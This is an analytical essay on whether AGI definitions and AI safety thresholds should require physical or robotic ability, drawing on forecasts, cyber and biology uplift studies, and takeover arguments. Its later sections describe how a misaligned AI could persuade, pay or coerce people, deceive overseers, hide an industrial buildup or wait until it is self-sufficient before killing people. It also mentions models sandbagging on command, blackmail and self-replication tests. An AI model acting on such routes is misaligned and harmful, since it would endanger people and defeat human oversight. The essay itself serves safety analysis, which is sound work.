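Such an experiment used to be expensive. Hiring a team of top forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, so a researcher could put both versions to many AI systems cheaply. However, the first item on Alexander's list of things researchers still need to test is conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chances of another. The question "If AI passed the other three tests in 2028, when would it assemble the car?" calls for a conditional forecast, and nobody could score the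 answers for years.

### "Every task" and "every occupation"

AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, has run a wording experiment that is closer to this design. In its largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), it questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and gave each, at random, one of two descriptions of the point at which machines could replace human labour.

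One group estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, whether or not anyone adopted the machines. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that this would be feasible for every task by 2047 and for every occupation by 2116.

The answers are 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, a gap of 69 years. Yet an occupation seems to be little more than a bundle of tasks, so it is hard to see which occupation machines could not do once they can do every task. One might even expect the date for tasks to be the later one, since "every task" could include things that are nobody's job.

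This difference cannot come from a physical requirement, because both descriptions include physical work. It also cannot come from the two groups holding different views about AI, because researchers were assigned to them at random. People asked about occupations may picture everything a nurse or plumber does, including the awkward parts, while people asked about tasks may picture short, well-defined pieces of work. The questionnaire may have encouraged this, because the occupations group answered questions about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, before the final question about all occupations.

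The researchers' dates have also moved a long way between surveys. In 2022, the same two wordings produced 2060 and 2164, so in one year the "every task" date moved 13 years earlier and the "every occupation" date 48 years earlier. The three-year gap on Metaculus is small enough by comparison that differences in wording other than the Ferrari test could explain it.

### Is a model car a good test?

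Critics of the Metaculus questions argue that the criteria are all harmless tests, such as having a robot assemble a model Ferrari, and that passing them does not make a system dangerous without further assumptions about what else it can do.

A robot test would come too late to serve as a safety trigger, because a model could help a novice make a biological weapon years before a robot running on it could fit a toy's steering wheel. But the test would be much too weak for someone worried about AI that no longer needs people, because building one toy once is very poor evidence that AI could run the mines and factories a self-sufficient AI population would require.

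But Metaculus wrote the question as a forecasting target, so a fairer complaint is that building the car does not show generality. A developer could meet the robot criterion by training a robot on that exact kit until it succeeds. This is a realistic concern in 2026, since most demonstrations of robot manipulation involve systems tuned to particular tasks in particular settings. Epoch AI advises against assuming that a robot's skills transfer to objects or tasks it was not trained on unless somebody has explicitly shown it.

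Traders on Manifold lean towards this criticism. In the market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, they give a 76% chance that the system resolving the general question will not deserve to be called AGI. But only a handful of people traded, and the market's creator will decide the answer by personal judgment.

The defence of the robot test is that anybody can check whether the car is finished, even if they disagree about the nature of intelligence. The State of AI Report 2026, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, and Lee asks how anyone will score the prediction a year later. Benaich does grade the report's predictions in public, and counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But without a definition, even a conscientious grader would have to decide what "AGI" meant after seeing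 what happened.

Building the kit also requires several skills that are difficult for robots, including following a long set of instructions, picking out the right small part, lining it up and noticing when something has gone wrong. When Metaculus published the question in 2020, it was reasonable to infer that a robot that could do all this could do a great deal else. That inference is weaker if a developer trains a robot specifically to build the car.

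Most of the weakness could be fixed while keeping the result clear. Judges could choose an unfamiliar kit on the day of the test, set a time limit and require success in, say, nine attempts out of ten. These changes would test transfer and reliability, which a single demonstration does not.

Such a change might move the date by years. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected a machine to match a kindergartner at building with LEGO by March 2027, and a reliable, general household robot by August 2032. Housework is more varied than LEGO, so reliability accounts for only part of the difference. Opinion about household robots was also divided. In December 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* put the chance of one existing before 2030 at 49%.

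### The Epoch AI robotics series

Metaculus has a separate set of ten questions about robots, the Epoch AI Robotics series, launched in 2026. Most of them concern money, production and deployment, and none uses robots to decide whether AI is general. The Metaculus estimates below were current on 5 December 2026.

| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By what date could general-purpose robots put up a small house unaided? | August 2032 | 16 |
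| Will an organisation or state launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| How many robotics companies will reach a valuation above $100 billion before 2032? | 4.49 | 15 |
| What share of high-precision reducers will Chinese manufacturers ship by the end of 2030? | 67.3% | 11 |
| What is the most drone deliveries that will be made in a single year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 |
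| Will any national armed forces deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in an active conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25.1% | 53 |

Another question is how widespread robots will be in American homes by 2033. Metaculus will score it by counting how many of several criteria are met, and forecasters expect 3.77.

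Reducers are the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a robot's joint. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) points out that people can copy software almost freely but have to manufacture every robot. A breakthrough in robot skill would therefore change little until factories had enough parts, including reducers. The Ferrari test can't detect a reducer shortage because it needs only one robot.

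Deployment figures have a different weakness. They can rise without any improvement in AI. Many military ground vehicles are teleoperated, with a person steering from a distance. Forecasters on Metaculus cite 15,000 of these vehicles for Ukraine in 2025 and an expected 30,000 in 2026. If the number kept doubling every year, it would reach 480,000 in 2030, about half the million that the question requires. Even a million would mainly be evidence that the vehicles were cheap and useful, and might be no evidence of whether AI could run them.

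Only the house question is clearly about what robots can do unaided. Its task is much harder than the model car, yet its date is just 21 months later than the October forecast for general AI. That comparison is weak, because one forecast comes from 16 people and the other from about 1,900. The separate date is still useful, because a reader can compare it with any cognitive-only forecast, including those for 2027 and 2050, and see which ability is expected to come later.

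## The case for leaving physical ability out

People who would leave physical ability out of safety thresholds argue that AI could help cause severe harm before capable robots exist. If a threshold also required robot skill, a company could release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needed.

The case for leaving physical ability out holds if AI can cause severe harm in even one way that doesn't involve capable robots. The four main candidates are faster AI research that brings on the other dangers, cyberattack, weapons that people make with AI help, and power gained by persuading, paying or coercing people. If each had a 20% chance of leading to severe harm before capable robots arrive, and the four were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%. In practice the four risks tend to rise together as models improve, so the combined chance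 is probably lower, but it can't be below 20%.

But a company that sets a separate threshold for each harm must judge each route to harm separately. Strong evidence about cyberattacks does not justify ignoring laboratory skill when the company sets a threshold for weapons.

### Amodei's definition of powerful AI

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines the level of AI that worries him most as a system without a body. He calls it "powerful AI" and summarizes it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has the tools of a person working remotely, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and internet access. With these it can order materials, direct experiments, give people instructions, and operate existing robots and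 laboratory equipment. Its owner could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although waiting for physical events might slow them down.

This definition includes control of existing machines through a computer but sets no minimum for what those machines can do. Powerful AI could therefore exist even if no robot can wire a house.

Amodei considers the lack of a body the best counterargument to the claim that such a system could take over the world, but he gives three replies. The system could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars. It could speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots. And it might not need a physical presence at all, since people already do many things for someone they have never met.

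The last reply, that a system could act through people, gives the most support to a threshold that doesn't require robots. Acting through people is possible now and would work for many kinds of harm. Hijacking existing machines is more limited, since a hijacked car can block a road or kill somebody but can't repair a power line. Building a fleet of robots would take time, and the system would depend on people until the fleet was ready, so that reply amounts to a claim that robots would soon follow.

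Amodei also asks readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world, and to consider, as a national security adviser would, whether a country of these people could dominate the world through weapons, cyber operations, influence operations or manufacturing. The comparison is vivid but a little misleading, because people can do physical work themselves. AI in a data centre could run the cyber and influence operations by itself, but would need people or machines elsewhere to make weapons and staff factories.

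### Faster AI research

Faster AI research leaves less time to prepare for every other danger. Suppose a dangerous ability normally appears 12 months after the first warning signs, and a company needs eight months to install safeguards, so it has four months to spare. If AI doubles the pace of progress, the ability appears after six months, two months before the safeguards are ready.

Anthropic relies on this reasoning when it evaluates AI research but not robotics research. Amodei writes that AI already produces much of the company's code and substantially speeds up its work. He thinks one generation of AI might be building the next by itself within one or two years. METR's November estimate that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, though uncertain, supports his account.

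The weakness of this argument is that faster research is harmful only if it leads to some other danger. If cyberattacks, weapons and persuasion all turned out to be minor problems, the main danger might come from better robots, and a robot requirement would look more reasonable. Even then, it would be a poor trigger, because the faster research that produced the robots would also shorten the time between a successful robot test and the harm.

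### Cyberattack

Cyberattack is the clearest case, because an attacker can do all the work through a computer. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It reports that both OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The network's designers had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

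Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Progress has been fast. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best models released up to October 2025 completed apprentice-level cyber tasks only half the time. No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

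The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same help. Testing without safeguards is appropriate for a capability threshold, because a company must know what a model can do before deciding which safeguards it needs.

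Evidence from real attacks is less dramatic. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). AI has made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses with tools that a typical attacker could already obtain. Earlier in November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the flood of newly discovered software flaws. However, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

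Such attacks could cause physical damage without any new robots, because computers already control pumps, valves and power switches. The damage would depend largely on how quickly people could make repairs. A cyberattack could plausibly cause more than the $1 billion in property damage that California's SB 53 counts as catastrophic, but it's much harder to see how one could kill most of humanity. If a cyber threshold also required skill with robots, a company could disregard AISI's result until the same model controlled a robot well, even though that skill would make no difference to the attack.

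### Weapons made by people with AI help

Weapons are a harder case because somebody has to do skilled physical work to make them. If written advice doesn't let untrained people do that work, a weapons threshold based on advice alone will be met too early. Researchers call the extra ability a model gives its user "uplift", and some have measured it in laboratories.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble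 the work of producing a virus. Their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at most individual tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a slight hindrance or a large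 benefit.

The trial was too small to settle whether AI helps, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one project. All of these would make a real attempt harder, and AI might help with some of them.

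Models help much more with biology on paper. The three results below compare people who had AI models with people who had only the internet. The first comes from a 2026 study described in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

| Work tested | Effect of access to AI models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Biology tasks on a computer | Novices were 4.16 times as accurate | *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* |
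| Writing a laboratory plan | Non-experts had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one | AISI |
| Work at the laboratory bench | Success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely, with wide uncertainty | Hong and colleagues |

Accuracy, odds and success rates are different measures, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that much of the benefit disappears between planning and lab work. Scores on written tests are an even worse guide to success in the lab. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet nobody knew how much that would help a novice.

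The gap has several possible explanations, and the obvious one, a lack of hands-on skill, has some support. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching somebody work shows things that text can't. But a weak effect could also mean that the models gave bad advice, that novices didn't know what to ask, or that too few people took part, and none of these would make physical ability the barrier.

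*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that bad advice was a large part of the problem. The paper re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one task that began with planning on a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had planned correctly and that only 12 of them (21%) had succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could work, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 12 out of 29, or 41%.

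That figure may overstate the novices' skill at the bench, since people who planned well may also have been more careful there. Still, many participants failed before their physical skill could affect the result. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and expect that a new trial could find more uplift. However, the models' better advice does not yet show that people would do better work at the bench.

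Other researchers doubt that ordinary laboratory skill is much of a barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, even without supervision, while expert judgment takes years. It points out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that teenagers do competent work in student competitions. The 2025 trial supports the paper on individual skills, since more than half of the internet group grew cells. The trial gives less support to the idea that a few weeks are enough for a whole project, because only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks in eight weeks.

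Some evidence from AISI points the other way. It reported in 2025 that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such pattern in the task they examined. AISI describes its studies only briefly, and the pattern may arise because motivated people both use a model more and work harder. Newer trials should help, and Reflection, an AI developer, says in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Its completed test covered only written plans, and the company acknowledges that this misses laboratory skill and troubleshooting.

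If a much larger trial with 2026 models still found almost no effect, even though the advice was good, that would be strong evidence that novices lack a skill they can't get from a chatbot. Companies would then have reason to raise the threshold for helping novices. The result would be a reason to test models with people in a laboratory, but it wouldn't make a robot's skill relevant. We would also learn little from it about a group that already has hands-on skill and lacks only expert knowledge, the kind of team that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes.

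Even a modest effect could matter when the possible harm is enormous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 estimate of a 1.4-fold uplift is far below that level, so it gives no reason for alarm about the models available that summer.

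Laboratory machines might eventually replace some human skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that AI agents matched or exceeded experts on practical biology tasks done by computer, and in one case a laboratory robot successfully ran a model's instructions. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments and run the instruments, though people built and stocked it and had to help with a few equipment failures. For now, such laboratories reduce the skill a user needs but still need people.

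### Persuading, paying or coercing people

An AI system could also gain power through people who don't intend harm. It might persuade them that its plans are good, pay them for work whose purpose they don't know, or threaten to reveal their secrets. Human rulers have always relied on other people to do physical work for them in similar ways. In Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI, Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

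Evidence for the separate abilities is growing. AISI's trends report finds that models have become more persuasive and that people increasingly entrust AI agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. The institute also tests the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, including passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing power. Success rates on these simplified tests rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% for two models by summer 2025. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. Amodei lists blackmail, a form of coercion, among the behaviours that AI systems have already shown.

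None of this shows that a model could build and keep a large organisation of human helpers. Changing someone's opinion in an experiment is much easier than getting them to do risky work for months, and every extra helper is another person who might become suspicious. For an AI acting alone, recruiting people is probably the route with the weakest evidence.

Serious harm from AI without physical ability is much more plausible if a person is in charge. A dictator or company executive already has employees, money and legal authority, so AI would only have to make them more effective. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei names AI companies as a risk, because some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users and could use their products to brainwash them. A company could do this without robots.

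### Computer-based ability is easier to test

Leaving physical ability out is also practical, because computer tests are quicker, cheaper and easier to repeat than laboratory trials. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model. The 2025 laboratory trial would have taken nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time if everyone had attended every session (153 people × 39 sessions × 4 hours). Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, six months after it ended, when companies had already released newer models.

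The result of a robot test depends on the robot as well as the model. If a robot drops a part, the model may have given the wrong command, or the gripper may be poor. A company could make the same model pass by buying a better gripper. To get comparable results, evaluators would have to agree on standard hardware and keep updating it.

But an easy test can still measure the wrong thing. Anyone relying on biology exams in 2025 would have greatly overestimated how much AI helped novices with lab work. Computer tests can also underestimate a model's ability. AISI found that some models can deliberately perform badly when told to, although by late 2025 it had not detected any doing so without instructions.

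A sensible compromise is to use computer tests to trigger safeguards and laboratory trials to check whether the trigger is set at the right level. Companies would install safeguards when a quick computer test indicated possible danger, and could relax them if a good laboratory trial with current models found no real danger. Anyone who wanted to remove a safeguard would therefore have to run the slower test first.

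### Objections and replies

One complaint is that "cognitive tasks" is too vague for a threshold. Cotra argues that people interpret phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in massively different ways. In laboratory work, for example, judging by eye whether cells are healthy seems cognitive, but a person learns to do it at the bench. The best reply is to count any job a person could do remotely with the equipment that Amodei lists. That would include judging cells from a photograph but not handling the dish. This definition leaves open how many such jobs AI must do, and how well, but adding a robot test wouldn't answer those questions either.

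Critics can also say that a system that excels at desk work but can't affect much beyond it may meet a cognitive-only threshold. False alarms do harm, because filters against weapons advice can block legitimate biologists, and people may stop listening to a company that keeps announcing dangers that never appear. This objection is strong against a single broad threshold, such as matching people at most remote work, because that ability alone doesn't indicate which harm to expect. It is weaker against thresholds for particular harms. A model that can break into a well-defended network has already shown the ability that matters, and evaluators don't need to ask about robots to assess how many copies could run and what access they would have.

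The most serious objection is that people can refuse to help a system that depends on them for physical work. Technicians could stop replacing failed parts, laboratory workers could walk out and power companies could cut the supply. But refusal would come too late to prevent some harms. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest attack was over in less than a working day. A terrorist who wants to make a weapon is also unlikely to refuse to help, and people can't refuse to take part in a plan they don't know about. To discover it, they would need logs, monitoring and checks on the model's behaviour, which are among the safeguards that an early threshold is supposed to bring in. Cotra agrees that developers should not wait for a self-sufficient AI population before introducing measures to control AI.

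People's refusal to help is a much better protection against an AI system that would try to kill everyone. Such a system would first need to be able to survive without people, or it would destroy itself along with them. Until then, it would have to keep a great many people alive and working, and they would have time to notice what it was doing.

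## The case for requiring physical ability

The central argument for a physical requirement is that an AI system that depends on people for electricity and chips can't outlive them. The most extreme outcomes that people expect from AI, such as AI that survives without humanity or replaces most human labour, all require physical work like digging up ore, repairing power lines and lifting patients out of bed. A forecaster who announces one of these events once AI has mastered desk work is too early, possibly by decades.

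Google DeepMind's minimal-set method leads to the same conclusion, because a world that runs without people would need the work that miners, electricians and chip technicians now do. People who hold this view can still accept that AI could do terrible damage without robots.

### A test in which everyone dies

Ajeya Cotra published the best-developed definition of this kind in Planned Obsolescence on 5 January 2026, partly in reply to claims that AGI had already arrived. Cotra thought the term "AGI" had become too easy to water down and wanted a more concrete milestone. Under this definition, an AI population is self-sufficient if the AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power plants and robots, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

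First, the AI systems would have to stay switched on. Their robots would need to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power infrastructure and the buildings that house the chips. The systems would then have to multiply. At first they might fit more copies onto the same hardware by writing more efficient code or training smaller models to imitate larger ones. Once those gains ran out, they would need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power sources. They would also have to build and repair the robots that did this work.

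A failure anywhere in this chain would eventually stop the growth. For example, AI systems that could design excellent chips would still need a way to mine quartz. The word "indefinitely" makes the test harder, because the AI systems would have to find new materials as old ones ran short, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this to require science well beyond what people know today.

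The milestone also depends on deployment. Suppose AI could run power plants with robots, but the power companies still employed people. If everyone died, the AI systems might not be able to build robots fast enough to save the grid, so they would fail the test despite having the ability. Cotra considers this an advantage in a forecasting target. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Someone who expects a delay of decades disagrees with Cotra about the future in an important way, and a forecast of ability alone would hide that disagreement.

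Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten, by early 2036.

Nobody can run this test, so forecasters would have to infer the result from how much work people still do. Cotra expects a confusing period in which robots are everywhere, AI does most of the research, and a few people do odd jobs that may or may not be essential.

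In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra distinguishes three levels of automation that a sector of the economy can reach.

| Level | What would happen if people stopped working in the sector |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output falls, perhaps catastrophically, but machines still produce something |
| Parity | Output falls by less than it would if the sector lost its AI systems |
| Supremacy | Output rises, because people were only getting in the way |

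Farming has not reached even adequacy, because tractors and combine harvesters multiply what farmers can grow but would stand idle without operators. A barely self-sufficient AI population needs roughly adequacy across the industries that produce and power AI. It could be slow and wasteful, and its robots could be much worse than human workers, as long as they kept everything going. Cotra places supremacy in those industries well beyond that point, so a forecaster who used "AI no longer needs people" to mean supremacy would give a later date than Cotra does.

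Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had proposed a similar definition by December 2024. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*, he would call an AI an AGI if it could continue civilisation on its own after all humans vanished and it was given a robot body. Buterin admits that this is very hard to measure, but thinks it captures the difference between a tool that constantly needs human input and a self-sufficient form of life.

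In Buterin's thought experiment, the AI is given a robot body, while Cotra's AI systems have only the machines that exist when people die. An AI could therefore meet Buterin's definition while the world still had far too few robots to meet Cotra's. Buterin's version is closer to a test of ability, but the result would depend on how good a body we imagine. Buterin uses "superintelligence" only for the point at which people no longer add anything to productivity, as in chess. This is close to what Cotra calls supremacy.

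### Cotra and Lee on the date

Cotra later debated the milestone with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk. They use the same definition but give very different forecasts. Cotra again gives better than even odds that AI will reach the milestone within ten years. Lee gives less than a 10% chance within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

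Lee's scepticism comes largely from reporting on simpler robots. Six years before the debate, Lee visited a university campus where Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that travel at four miles an hour, were bringing people lunch. They worked well, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee can't identify any major hardware breakthrough they needed. Lee suspects that reliability, repair costs and thin profit margins held them back. Even after somebody builds a prototype with all the abilities of a human body, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion affordable copies.

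Cotra replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, which are not very useful mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the robots' bodies, especially the hands, are still far from adequate.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers never write down. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, even though they would have excellent hands and plenty of intelligence. This suggests that even a perfect general-purpose robot would not be enough.

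Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge before anyone disappears, because automating the work is profitable. She adds that AI systems may also become very good at learning an unfamiliar job from textbooks and trial and error. The first answer is plausible for chip factories, where demand is enormous, but Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that it is weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers they depend on. For those suppliers, Cotra relies on robots becoming general enough to handle tasks they weren't trained for.

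Cotra also thinks AI might become self-sufficient without large numbers of humanoid robots. Very capable systems could direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this could take decades, but doesn't rule it out. A definition that named robots would miss this possibility, which is a good reason to base the physical requirement on whether AI could carry on without people rather than on a list of robot skills.

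### Why AI might need people alive

Cotra chose this milestone partly because of its connection with human extinction. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* sets out the reasoning in detail ("TAI" stands for transformative AI):

1. An AI system with long-term goals has to keep running, or have successors that keep running, in order to pursue them.
2. It runs on electricity and chips that people supply, and the chips last only about five to seven years.
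3. If it killed everyone before it could replace their work, it would soon stop running too.
4. It therefore has a strong reason to wait until it is self-sufficient.

AI Impacts adds that the system would need practice as well as physical ability. Most people are physically able to do a chip technician's job, but they would still have to learn it. An AI system that killed everyone, assuming it could work out how to make chips afterwards, would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. A chip factory is much harder to hide than a deceptive intention, so people might notice if the system practised first.

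A commenter on the post objected that it overlooks ways to make the problem easier. For instance, an AI system might stockpile spare chips, run fewer copies and draw power from its own solar panels, which would give it years after the attack to learn the remaining skills. This would still be risky, but much less so, and the industry an AI system needs on the day of an attack could therefore be far smaller than the industry that supports AI today.

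Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AI wants to survive. His Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* describes a project on whether AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. This would be extremely hard because people are so numerous and scattered. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. AI would have to keep operating after society collapsed in order to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

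The RAND team therefore counts the ability to operate without human support among four things AI would need to cause human extinction. The others are the objective of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, and the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough. This reasoning applies even to an AI system that does not aim to preserve itself, but it requires less than Cotra's milestone does. The system would have to keep running only until the last survivors were dead, perhaps a few years, and stockpiles might be enough for that.

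One of Vermeer's own scenarios may not require even that much. A few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, could make the planet uninhabitable. If AI tricked people into making and releasing enough of them, it might not have to keep running afterwards. The plan would still take a huge amount of physical work, but humans could do it.

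### Takeover, mistakes and hidden plans

AI could also take control of the world and leave people alive. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that AI could rule without robots by enslaving people, or kill everyone without robots if it also destroyed itself. AI would need an independent robotic industry only to rule a world without people.

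*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI (systems that act strongly against their developers' intentions) took over. Greenblatt guesses that about half of all people would die on average, and that the chance of literal extinction would be about 25%. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial growth by less than a month, so the AI might spare them even if it had only a very slight preference for doing so.

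Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. One commenter put the chance that such AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, which would make extinction much more likely. But if Greenblatt is roughly right, humanity would survive three out of four takeovers while losing control of its future. A threshold designed only around extinction would not cover most AI takeovers.

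The order of events is a further problem for such a threshold. Of Greenblatt's 25 percentage points, about 15 come from industrial expansion, in which AI might boil the oceans or use up the biosphere for materials and energy. Much of that could happen long after the takeover, and Greenblatt counts any extinction within 300 years. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* similarly argues, in reply to Vermeer's team, that AI would not need to act quickly once people have lost control.

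Suppose AI took control in 2032 with the help of human allies, put people to work building its industry, and became self-sufficient in 2045. Even with an accurate forecast of when AI would become self-sufficient, anyone who waited until then to introduce safeguards would be 13 years too late.

An AI might also kill everyone because it overestimated its ability to survive without people. It could attack believing that it could run a chip factory, for example, and then shut down a few months later when the power failed. AI Impacts acknowledges that its argument doesn't cover systems without long-term goals, or those willing to destroy themselves along with everyone else. It replies that a system without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources and kill people. That is reasonable for an AI acting on its own motives, but a person who wanted everyone dead could give it that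 goal. Vermeer's point about scattered survivors is more reassuring here, because it means a sudden, careless attack is unlikely to kill everybody.

An AI might also become self-sufficient without people understanding what that meant. In one ending of AI 2027, a fictional scenario about rapid AI progress, the US government uses a superintelligent AI to industrialise quickly and openly build robots. The AI deceives the government about its intentions and releases a biological weapon once there are enough robots.

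*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a more secretive plan, in which AI rules one country through human puppets and builds its industry there, mostly underground. The essay suggests this might take about a year, but that an industry that has to grow to roughly the size of the world economy could be difficult to hide. The public version seems more plausible to me for that reason, and more troubling for forecasters.

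Anyone could count the robots, and most people would see them as good news. A physical milestone can show when AI would be able to do without people, but not whether it would try to.

### Physical work as a share of the economy

Another argument for a physical requirement is about economic work rather than extinction. OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to "most economically valuable work", and much of that work is physical. A reader of the AI blog Second Thoughts objected to a definition of AGI given there, arguing that more than a quarter of US GDP comes from industries that rely heavily on physical labour.

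A quarter is well short of half, so this figure alone doesn't show that AI needs a body to do most valuable work. But many people outside those industries, such as nurses and shop assistants, also have to be present to do their jobs. The Epoch AI analyst who studied remote work used a language model to sort tasks and found that only about 34% could be done remotely. By that count, AI that works only through a computer could not do most tasks, though it might still do most of the work by value if remote tasks are better paid.

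Restrepo (2025) defines AGI as making it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. In that model, workers' share of national income eventually falls to zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption, so that physical work takes far more computing power to automate than cognitive work. In its example, AI automates cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. In between, workers still receive about half of all income. These dates are illustrative, not a forecast, but the example shows how people could remain economically important long after AI had taken over cognitive work.

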